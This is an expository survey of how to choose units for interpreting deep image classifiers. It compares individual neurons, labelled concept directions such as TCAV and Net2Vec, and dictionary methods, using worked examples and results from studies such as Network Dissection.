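# Learned directions and dictionary features as units for interpreting deep image classifiers

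## Neurons, directions and what a change of coordinates does

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and scores each of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. A typical layer produces hundreds of unlabelled numbers for every patch of the image, and nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. One way to make them readable is to rewrite them in new coordinates, in the hope that each coordinate tracks something a person recognises, such as fur, stripes or a wheel.

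Researchers disagree about how to choose the coordinates. Some keep the network's own neurons, while others start from human labels, regularities in the activations, or the classifier's decisions. All of these approaches share the same set-up and the same piece of linear algebra, but the algebra doesn't fully settle which coordinates to use.

### Splitting the classifier

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) split a classifier f into two functions, f = g∘h. The function h maps an image x to the activation a = h(x), the vector of numbers at a chosen layer, and g maps a to the class scores. The researcher chooses where to split the network. If the split is just before the last layer, g usually computes only a weighted sum plus a constant for each class, while an early split leaves most of the network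 inside g.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers in most of this research, run the same detectors at every position in the image, so one image gives a grid of activation vectors at each layer rather than a single vector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's output as a cube with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports that each neuron runs on hundreds of patches. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, has 256 channels, so each position gives a point in a 256-dimensional space. Some researchers keep the grid, while others average over positions to get one vector per image.

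A neuron is one of the original axes of a layer's activation space; in a convolutional layer, it is one channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as any weighted combination of neurons, so a single neuron is the direction with a weight of one on itself and zero on the rest. "Unit" means any coordinate used to describe the layer, whether original or new.

"Concept" is harder to define. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that gives each image a number between 0 and 1. That includes "contains a wheel", but also "contains a wheel or has an odd number of pixels". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had the same difficulty with "feature", the usual word for whatever a network represents. They considered three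 definitions: arbitrary functions of the input, properties that humans understand, and properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. For interpreting a classifier, it is more useful to define a concept narrowly, as a property of images that people can recognise.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property common to all three and found none. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five concepts feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections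 between concepts.

### Fur and wheels

Take a layer with only two neurons, and suppose that its images vary in just two ways, in how much fur they show and how much wheel. Each step of fur adds 2 to the first neuron and 1 to the second, so fur has the direction (2,1). Wheel has the direction (1,2). An image with 3 of fur and 1 of wheel then gives

3·(2,1) + 1·(1,2) = (7,5).

Both neurons respond to both concepts. Someone who sees only the 7 on the first neuron cannot tell 3 of fur and 1 of wheel from 7 of wheel and no fur at all. The two neurons together leave no such doubt, because they supply two equations in two unknowns:

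2·fur + wheel = 7  
fur + 2·wheel = 5

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 3·fur = 9, so fur = 3 and wheel = 1. For any activation (a₁, a₂), fur = (2a₁ − a₂)/3 and wheel = (2a₂ − a₁)/3.

Fur adds to the activation along (2,1), but reading the amount of fur requires the weights (2/3, −1/3), which subtract some of the second neuron's value to cancel the wheel's contribution. Taking the dot product of the activation (7,5) with (2,1) instead gives 2·7 + 1·5 = 19, of which 15 comes from the fur and 4 from the wheel. "The fur direction" can mean either the vector along which fur is added or the vector of weights that reads it, and the two point the same way only when the fur and wheel directions are at right angles.

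The directions (2,1) and (1,2) are called atoms, and together they make a dictionary. The pair (3,1) is the code of the activation (7,5) and gives the amount of each atom in it. A decoder turns codes back into activations, here by multiplying and adding. An encoder turns activations into codes, here by solving the two equations. Fel and colleagues stack the activations of many images into a matrix A and write A ≈ UVᵀ, where the columns of V are the atoms and the rows of U are the codes. Several older methods are this factorisation under different constraints. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) observes the same of most methods that work without labels.

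### Why an invertible change loses nothing

Suppose the next layer computes a "car" score as −a₁ + 2a₂, which is 3 for the activation (7,5). Substituting a₁ = 2·fur + wheel and a₂ = fur + 2·wheel cancels the fur terms and leaves 3·wheel, which is again 3 for this activation. The classifier is the same, but the new description is clearer. It shows that the car score depends on wheels and ignores fur, whereas in the neurons' coordinates the score looked like a weighted difference between two mixed signals.

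Let M be any invertible matrix and let r = Ma be the activation a in new coordinates. If the next layer multiplies a by weights W, then Wa = (WM⁻¹)r, so a network with weights WM⁻¹ produces the same output from r as the original did from a. Elhage and colleagues make this point about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. Applying a random M to the embeddings and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different axes.

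In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied the argument to an image classifier. They took the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation Q to them. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose Qᵀ, so the function g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the same predictions from the rotated activations as g gave from the originals. Yet the number of distinct labelled concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80 per cent. We therefore cannot use a classifier's accuracy to judge whether a set of coordinates is readable.

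The version in Bau and colleagues undoes the rotation before applying g, so it holds for any g. Folding M⁻¹ into the next layer's weights is possible only if a linear map comes next. Many networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each neuron separately, and rotating before this step does not give the same result as rotating after it. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer with such a step has a privileged basis, because the step treats the neurons' axes differently from all other directions. This encourages concepts to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

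Any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps the information the classifier uses, even a random one, so keeping it is no special merit of the new units. Preserving this information becomes a meaningful requirement only when a researcher drops units, sets small or negative values to zero, allows only a few units to be active at once, or accepts an imperfect reconstruction. Kůr and colleagues note that if the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly, g receives the same input as before and f does not change; otherwise, the outputs may change.

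A small case shows how easily this happens. The activation (5,1) has the code 3 of fur and −1 of wheel. A negative amount of wheel means little to a person, and many methods forbid negative codes. Set the −1 to zero, decode, and the result is (6,3) in place of (5,1), which moves the car score from −3 to 0. (Dropping the wheel unit altogether would wipe out the car score on every image.)

In practice, reconstruction is also usually imperfect. Fel and colleagues applied three standard methods to the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and measured relative reconstruction errors between 0.54 and 0.66, where 0 is perfect. Researchers accept errors this large because the constraints that cause them also tend to make the units easier to interpret.

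### More concepts than neurons

With two concepts and two neurons, the amount of each concept can be calculated exactly. Adding a third concept, stripes, with the direction (1,1), gives three unknowns but only two equations. The activation (3,3) could then be 3 of stripes, or 1 of fur and 1 of wheel, and the equations don't determine which. It can help to know that concepts seldom appear together. If most images show only one of the three, stripes is the better guess.

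Elhage and colleagues built on this idea with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, and that the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are active at once. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

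"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether networks can store more features than they have dimensions. It trained very small networks on synthetic data, where they had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

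A polysemantic neuron in a real classifier does not by itself show superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows with a pigeonhole argument. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the original fur-and-wheel pair. Elhage and colleagues test for superposition by putting the directions into a matrix D as columns and checking whether DᵀD is invertible. For fur and wheel, DᵀD has rows (5,4) and (4,5) and determinant 9, so it is invertible and there is no superposition. Both neurons are polysemantic only because the concepts lie at an angle to them. If stripes is added, DᵀD is no longer invertible, which indicates superposition.

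More direct evidence is limited. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and no neuron detects only cars. This is what superposition would look like, but it is only one circuit in one network. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their small models.

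The deeper difficulty is that nobody has a list of the features a trained classifier uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers must estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary in which only a few atoms are active at a time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder's codes to calculate how many neurons would carry the features without interference, and reports superposition when that number exceeds the layer's width. This improves on simply saying that there are "more features than neurons", but the number can be no better than the autoencoder used to calculate it, so superposition in image classifiers remains a plausible hypothesis.

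Many dictionary methods nonetheless assume it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumptions formally in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, which studies DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without class labels. The dictionary has many more atoms than the layer has neurons, any two atoms are nearly perpendicular, and each activation uses only a few of them. Fur and wheel would not meet the first two conditions, because there are only as many atoms as neurons and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, compared with 0 for perpendicular directions.

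A dictionary of that kind is no longer an invertible change of coordinates, so it is not guaranteed to preserve all the information in the activations. Researchers make four demands of any transformation meant to replace the neurons. It must keep the information that the classifier uses. People must be able to recognise its units. A second run of the procedure must find the same units, and these must match real factors in the images rather than accidents of the fitting. Finally, the units must match the shape of the concepts, because a single straight direction cannot capture a concept that fills a plane or follows a curve.

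## The case for keeping individual neurons as the units

The simplest way to choose units is to keep the network's own neurons. A researcher then describes each activation by its neurons and works out what each neuron responds to, without adding new coordinates. The argument for this choice starts from the fact that image classifiers are not linear. In a network made only of linear layers, the choice would be arbitrary, since any other set of axes would do as well.

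### Why ReLU makes the neurons' axes special

ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two images give a layer of two neurons the values (3,2) and (3,5) just before ReLU. Neither pair contains a negative number, so ReLU leaves both unchanged and later layers can distinguish the images. If a 90-degree rotation is added before ReLU, sending (a,b) to (−b,a), the values become (−2,3) and (−5,3). ReLU then turns both into (0,3), and no later layer can recover the difference.

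Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified which changes of coordinates avoid this problem. An invertible matrix applied before ReLU can be replaced by a matrix applied after ReLU only if it reorders the neurons, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both. These operations do not change the set of axes.

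Retraining the later layers does not solve the problem when the rotation comes before ReLU. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took a small convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They rotated the first layer's values before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell badly, about as far as if they had never trained the frozen layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, instead rotated an AlexNet's activations after ReLU and retrained the layers above. The network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, against 51.9 per cent when they retrained the same layers without a rotation.

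So the axes matter in the network, but a neuron is readable only if concepts also line up with them. There is some evidence that training pushes activations that way. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a small network for handwritten digits whose nonlinearity acts along 48 chosen directions rather than along its 24 neurons. The activations clustered around the chosen directions after training but not before. This suggests that neurons matter in an ordinary network only because the nonlinearity acts along their axes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes that the most interpretable neurons are those active when the others are not. Neurons that tended to be active together with the rest did score lower on its index of interpretability, although this correlation cannot establish the cause.

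### The challenge from random directions

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single neurons deserved special attention. They collected the images that activated a given neuron most, and the images whose activations had the largest dot product with a random direction. Among handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded, in a sentence that Bau and colleagues quote, that "there is no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them.

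This is weak evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye from a few images per direction, without a fixed list of concepts or a score. Some of their descriptions, for both neurons and random directions, joined two different strokes with an "or", and descriptions that loose fit many sets of digits. Top images are also a poor sample. If similar images have similar activations, the images with the highest activations along almost any direction will resemble one another, regardless of how the rest of the data varies along it.

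### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues replaced this inspection with a fixed scoring procedure. They first assembled Broden, which merges five existing collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

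For each neuron, they recorded the activation at every position of every Broden image and set a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of those positions. A neuron's grid of activations is much coarser than the image, so they enlarged it to the image's size by interpolation and marked the pixels above the threshold. They then compared the marked region with the labelled region of each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

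IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both).

To score a neuron against a concept, Bau and colleagues counted the pixels across the whole dataset that were both marked by the neuron and labelled by people with the concept, then divided by the number that were marked, labelled or both. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 3,000 pixels as wheel, and 400 pixels are in both groups, the score is 400/3,600, or 0.11. They counted the neuron as a detector of any concept for which it scored above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they kept only the one with the highest score. They measured a whole layer by the number of different concepts its neurons detected, so ten wheel neurons added only one to the total.

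A cut-off of 0.04 is less lax than it looks, because the activation threshold keeps scores low by design. Two regions of 1,000 pixels each can reach 0.04 by sharing only 77, but if a concept covers 5 per cent of the pixels and a neuron marks 0.5 per cent, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also had human raters check the labels of neurons for which people could agree on a description. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

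### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used the score to test the claim about random directions. If most directions corresponded to interpretable concepts, rotating a layer would change which concepts its units matched, but not how many. In the rotation of 256 channels described earlier, the number of matched concepts fell by 80 per cent. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories.

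They also tried partial rotations. Any rotation of a 256-dimensional space consists of turns within separate planes. Raising the rotation matrix Q to a power α between 0 and 1 carries out that fraction of each turn, so α = 0 leaves the neurons as they were and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of detectors declined as α grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 object classes. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which had started with more, lost more.

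Zhou and colleagues also found a case that helps explain the 2013 result. In a rotated layer, the direction that best matched "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, so someone who looked only at those images would have called it a good head detector. But its score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron.

I think the rotation test shows that neurons in this kind of layer match more labelled concepts than random axes do, but the result depends on the layer. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and again found that rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. When they removed the ReLU after each block of layers and retrained the network, rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design with no nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased it. Even before rotation, ConvNeXt and the modified ResNet-50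 had far fewer interpretable units than the original ResNet-50. The argument from ReLU predicts these results, and they mean we can't assume that neurons are good units in a layer without such a nonlinearity.

The number of detectors also depends on training. It dropped markedly when Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's values during training, even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

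### Better than random, but better than learned?

The rotation test compared individual neurons with random directions, which are a weak alternative. In a layer with 256 neurons, a random direction of length one typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, so it blends hundreds of signals. No one proposes to interpret a classifier with such blends. The test did not include directions chosen or learned for interpretation, which are the serious alternative. In the fur-and-wheel layer, for example, well-chosen directions separate two concepts that both neurons mix.

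de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, did include a learned rival, though in language models. They matched each unit of one model with the most correlated unit of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. A rotation learned to maximise the match did much better than the models' own axes.

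The case for neurons seems stronger in vision networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied the same question there in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and de Varda and colleagues report that the neurons' axes in convolutional networks came much closer to the best learned rotation. This is probably the best evidence for neurons over learned axes. However, the score measures agreement with other networks and with brains, not how readable the axes are. The comparison also leaves out dictionaries with more atoms than the layer has neurons, because a rotation has exactly as many axes as there are neurons.

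If neurons were the natural units of vision, separately trained networks should also end up with similar ones, and to some extent they do. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the neurons of different image networks line up better than chance, even across architectures and training sets. Brown and colleagues are more sceptical. They matched the neurons of two separately trained networks as well as they could, and found that making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the correlation between matched neurons. In all but the narrowest networks, this correlation was lower than it was for two untrained networks.

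Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of channels at the join. Accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. When they allowed an arbitrary linear map instead, the combined network nearly matched the originals. Neurons in different networks therefore correspond in part, but some of the information the networks share lies in combinations of neurons.

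### What a researcher gains by keeping the channels

Neurons also have practical advantages. They require no fitting, so the researcher does not have to choose a number of atoms or worry that a second run will produce a different dictionary. The reconstruction error is zero because the code is the activation itself.

A channel is also part of the network's own computation, so a researcher can switch it off or follow its effects through the existing weights. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built a method on this. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If neuron j receives the input zⱼ, and the part that comes from neuron i is zᵢⱼ (the activation of i times the connecting weight),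 then i gets the share

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

of the relevance Rⱼ. Suppose that a neuron with relevance 3 receives 4 from one channel and 2 from another. The first channel gets 2 and the second gets 1, so the total is still 3. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the score.

An ordinary heatmap mixes the contributions of all channels. To separate them, Achtibat and colleagues choose one channel in a layer, set the relevance of the others to zero, and continue the backward pass from there. The resulting heatmap shows, for example, how the fur channel contributes to the "dog" score, and its values sum to that channel's contribution. To find out what a channel represents, they collect the images in which it had the most relevance, rather than those in which it was most active.

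In one example, a network had classified a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. The separate heatmaps linked the head to one channel for red spots and another for black eyes, and the body to two channels for dots. The ordinary heatmap gave no indication that the dotted texture was the most relevant feature.

The method also shows why merging channels that look alike can be a mistake. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in VGG-16, another standard classifier, that all responded to buttons and keys. The channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did almost the opposite. A person, or an algorithm that groups similar activations, might well combine all these channels into one "button" unit, hiding this difference.

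They also tested the method on people, with 25 participants for each type of explanation. When a classifier relied on a black border around the image, participants who saw the channel-based explanations noticed it in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the best of the four heatmap methods. No group saw explanations based on learned directions, so the study supports concept-based explanations more than it supports neurons in particular.

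### The trouble with polysemantic neurons

All this works best if each channel stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues assume this "for simplicity", but acknowledge that sets of channels generally encode concepts together. One of their findings shows what can go wrong. Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 responds to thin white strokes. In photographs of safes, whistles and mops, the strokes are the lettering of watermarks, which the classifier should ignore. In other photographs they are a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. "Thin white strokes" is arguably a single concept, but a user cannot tell from the channel's activation whether the classifier relied on a watermark. Deleting the channel to stop the classifier from relying on watermarks could also harm its recognition of pumas.

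Early studies found neurons that responded to much stranger mixtures of concepts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in the late layers of an image classifier tended to respond to several concepts, and synthesised an image for one of them that was part yellow dog and part bathtub. In GoogLeNet, another early classifier, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responded to both horses and dogs, and another that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

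Network Dissection is poorly suited to measuring how many neurons respond to more than one concept. It keeps only the highest-scoring label for each neuron, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be counted as a detector of just one of them. The low cut-off also hides mixed responses. The wheel neuron passes easily with a score of 0.11, although 600 of its 1,000 marked pixels are not on wheels. A large number of detectors therefore shows that many concepts have a neuron that responds to them, but not what else those neurons respond to.

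In defense of neurons, De Varda and colleagues point out that an axis can be special without being devoted to one concept, as long as it carries more of the relevant information than a random direction would. They are right, but this does not make the axis easier to interpret. *PURE* (2024) addresses that problem by splitting neurons. It hypothesizes that a neuron becomes polysemantic when several circuits, or chains of connected neurons, pass through it. The method clusters a neuron's uses by which lower-layer neurons contributed to each, then replaces the neuron with several "virtual" ones. This is still guided by the network's own connections, but the clusters have to be fitted, whereas the original neurons can be used without fitting anything.

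The boldest reply is that the problem has been exaggerated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, if the neurons are in layers with a nonlinearity. Nick Cammarata argues in a 2026 essay, cited by De Varda and colleagues, that neurons and circuits are already "clean" enough to study directly. If image classifiers behaved in the same way, there would be much less reason to learn a dictionary. But even a short list of polysemantic neurons may be hard to understand.

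Some concepts may have no single neuron that represents them well because the network spreads them over several. Network Dissection would miss these concepts because it scores neurons one at a time. Finding them requires learning a combination of channels for each labelled concept and comparing it with the best single channel, as the later method Net2Vec does.

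## The case for fixing directions with labelled concepts

Neurons have no labels, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. A researcher can instead start with a concept, collect examples of it, such as photographs of striped things, and find the direction in activation space associated with them. On this view, the direction means "stripes" only because people chose the examples that define it, so nobody has to guess its meaning afterwards.

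The labels settle less than this suggests. The same examples can yield quite different directions, depending on what the researcher fits to them.

### Weighting all the channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, kept Network Dissection's way of scoring but replaced the single channel with a weighted sum of every channel in the layer. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and with the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel labels. Channel k counts as "on" at a position if its activation Aₖ exceeds Tₖ, the same threshold as in Network Dissection. The predicted strength of the concept at that position is

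M = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ]),

where the bracket equals 1 if the channel is on and 0 if it is off, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Net2Vec marks the concept as present wherever M exceeds ½. Training adjusts the weights wₖ to make the marked regions fit the human labels.

A weighted sum has an advantage over a single channel on the images used to fit it, so Fong and Vedaldi compared the two on separate validation images. In the fifth convolutional layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7 per cent of concepts. This rose to 88.1 per cent when the task was only to tell whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. Most of the failures on this easier task look like overfitting, since 103 of the 133 concepts where the weights did worse had at most 20 positive training examples.

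Net2Vec tested how many channels a concept needs by keeping only the channels with the largest weights, retraining on those, and varying the number. In a layer of 256 channels, segmentation performance peaked at about 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at detecting a concept anywhere in the image levelled off by about 50 channels for most categories. Choosing channels by the size of their weights may not find the smallest sufficient set, so the true numbers could be lower. Still, a typical object seems to use more than one channel but far fewer than all of them. For this reason, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses a 16-channel version of Net2Vec as one of its baselines.

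The groups overlap. For example, one channel in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows and is useful for all three concepts.

Because each concept now has a vector of weights, the angles between concepts are also meaningful. With the segmentation weights, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosines of 0.81 and 0.73. With the weights for whole-image detection, they were "muzzle" and "paw". Both lists are sensible. They differ, even though the network, layer and concept are the same, because separating dog pixels from the rest of a picture and separating pictures with dogs from pictures without them are different problems with different solutions.

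Another weakness of the segmentation weights is that Fong and Vedaldi fitted and scored them only on images that contain the concept, so neither step penalizes a "wheel" direction that also activates on images without wheels.

### Does the classifier use the concept?

Net2Vec can show that a layer contains enough information to find a concept, but later layers may not use that information. For example, one could probably read the weather from the activations of a network that recognises fire engines, whether or not the weather affects any class score.

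*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter for the class "zebra". The user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and records the network's activations for both at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

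For each zebra photograph, with activation a, TCAV computes the directional derivative

S = ∇gₖ(a) · v,

where gₖ is the part of the network that turns the activation into the score for class k. S is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9.

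The score uses only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1, the same as a concept that dominates the decision. If g is a single linear layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so a given CAV can only score 0 or 1.

Any set of images, even a random one, also yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it does not. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test correctly ruled it out.

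The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment where it was roughly known which concept each network relied on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the caption should do badly. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the networks' performance on this test. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks picked the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

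This is encouraging, but a printed caption and a photograph of a cab are easy to tell apart. Distinguishing a concept from other things in the picture is harder when their activations overlap.

### Detecting a concept and encoding it

TCAV moves an activation along v and measures how the class score changes. This movement represents adding stripes only if v is the direction in which the network's activations change when stripes are added to an image. But the linear classifier that produced v was trained to detect stripes, which is a different task.

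In the fur-and-wheel layer, fur changes the activations along (2,1), the weights that detect it point along (2,−1), and the car score has the gradient (−1,2). The derivative of the car score is correctly −2 + 2 = 0 along the true fur direction, but −2 − 2 = −4 along the detector. TCAV uses the detector direction, so it would score fur as counting against "car" in every image, and with enough data all 500 repeats would give the same result.

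Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the detecting vector a filter and the encoding vector a pattern. A filter comes from predicting the label t from the activation a. To get the pattern, they turn the regression round and predict the activation from the label, a ≈ t·h + b. The least-squares solution over n images is

h = (1 / (n·σₜ²)) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄),

where ā and t̄ are the averages and σₜ² is the variance of the labels. If the labels are 0 and 1, this reduces to something very simple: the mean activation of the images with the concept minus the mean activation of the images without it.

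Their two-neuron example shows why a filter tilts. The concept adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so its direction is (1,0). A distractor, which could be brightness, varies at random along the vector (sin α, cos α), and each neuron also has independent noise of variance σ². Among vectors with a first weight of 1, the one that gives the least variable output has a second weight of

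w₂ = −sin α · cos α / (σ² + cos² α).

Take α = 45°, so that brightness moves both neurons together, and σ² = 0.125. Then w₂ = −0.5/0.625 = −0.8. The detector (1,−0.8) is 39 degrees from the concept's direction because subtracting most of the second neuron's activation removes most of the brightness. This cuts the variance of the output from 0.625 to 0.225 while the gap between the two groups stays at 1. The difference of means is, on average, the concept's direction (1,0), because brightness has the same average in both groups.

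Pahde and colleagues also built a small TCAV test around a concept that the model could detect but did not use. The sensitivity measured with the filter changed with the angle of the distractor, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern stayed at zero. TCAV therefore overcomes the objection that a concept may be decodable yet unused, but only if the vector is an encoding direction, which the usual CAV is not.

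The tests on real networks used pairs of images that differed only in an inserted artefact or a swapped body part, and the difference in activations served as the true direction. On three datasets, and at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the pattern was closer to this direction than the filter was. The filter separated the two groups better, as expected.

The largest gain came from removing a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, and VGG-16 learned to rely on it. Its accuracy was 82 per cent on clean test images but 28 per cent when every test image had the timestamp. They then fine-tuned the network with a penalty on the squared derivative of its output along the CAV. Accuracy on the stamped images rose to between 30 and 37 per cent when the CAV was one of four kinds of filter, and to 69 per cent when it was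 the pattern. Using the pattern lowered accuracy on clean images by two points.

The difference was much smaller in other cases. On ResNet-50, the same correction gave 71 per cent with the pattern and 69 with the best filter. For sticking plasters, a real artefact in the dataset, VGG-16 went from 75 per cent to 79 with the pattern and 78 with the best filters. The pattern seems to be rarely much worse than the filters and sometimes far better.

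However, the difference of means cancels a distractor only if the distractor is unrelated to the label. If the images with the concept are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means in the example becomes about (1.35, 0.35), which is 15 degrees off the concept's true direction. Similarly, photographs of zebras tend to contain grass, and averaging over more of them won't remove the grass from the learned direction. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

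They still recommend the filter for detecting whether a concept is present, as in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which classify images from the outputs of concept detectors. Some newer methods learn a filter and a pattern together, without labels.

### Writing a class as a sum of concepts

TCAV takes one concept at a time, so a user can test ten concepts without learning whether they cover most of the decision. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, tried to account for the whole class score. At the last layer, the score for class k is wₖ·a plus a constant, and they write the class's weight vector as

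wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r.

Each q is the weight vector of a concept detector, centred and rescaled to length one. Each s is a coefficient, and r is the residual, the part that the concepts don't explain. The detectors cover 660 objects and parts from Broden. The method starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds whichever one shrinks r the most. It keeps every coefficient positive because people find negative amounts of a concept, such as "minus sofa", hard to interpret. Taking the dot product of both sides with the vector a splits any image's score into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual.

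For one photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21 per cent of the score, "palm" 8 per cent and the residual 46 per cent. The method can also show when a correct classification relies on an odd concept. VGG-16 correctly labelled a picture as a crosswalk, but "airplane" was among the main contributions.

Detectors are the right vectors for decomposing a class's weights, because those weights are themselves a detector. In the fur-and-wheel layer, the car weights (−1,2) point exactly along the wheel detector, so "car" decomposes into wheel alone. If nobody had labelled wheels, the fur detector (2,−1) could help only with a negative coefficient, so the method would leave it out and the entire class would end up in the residual.

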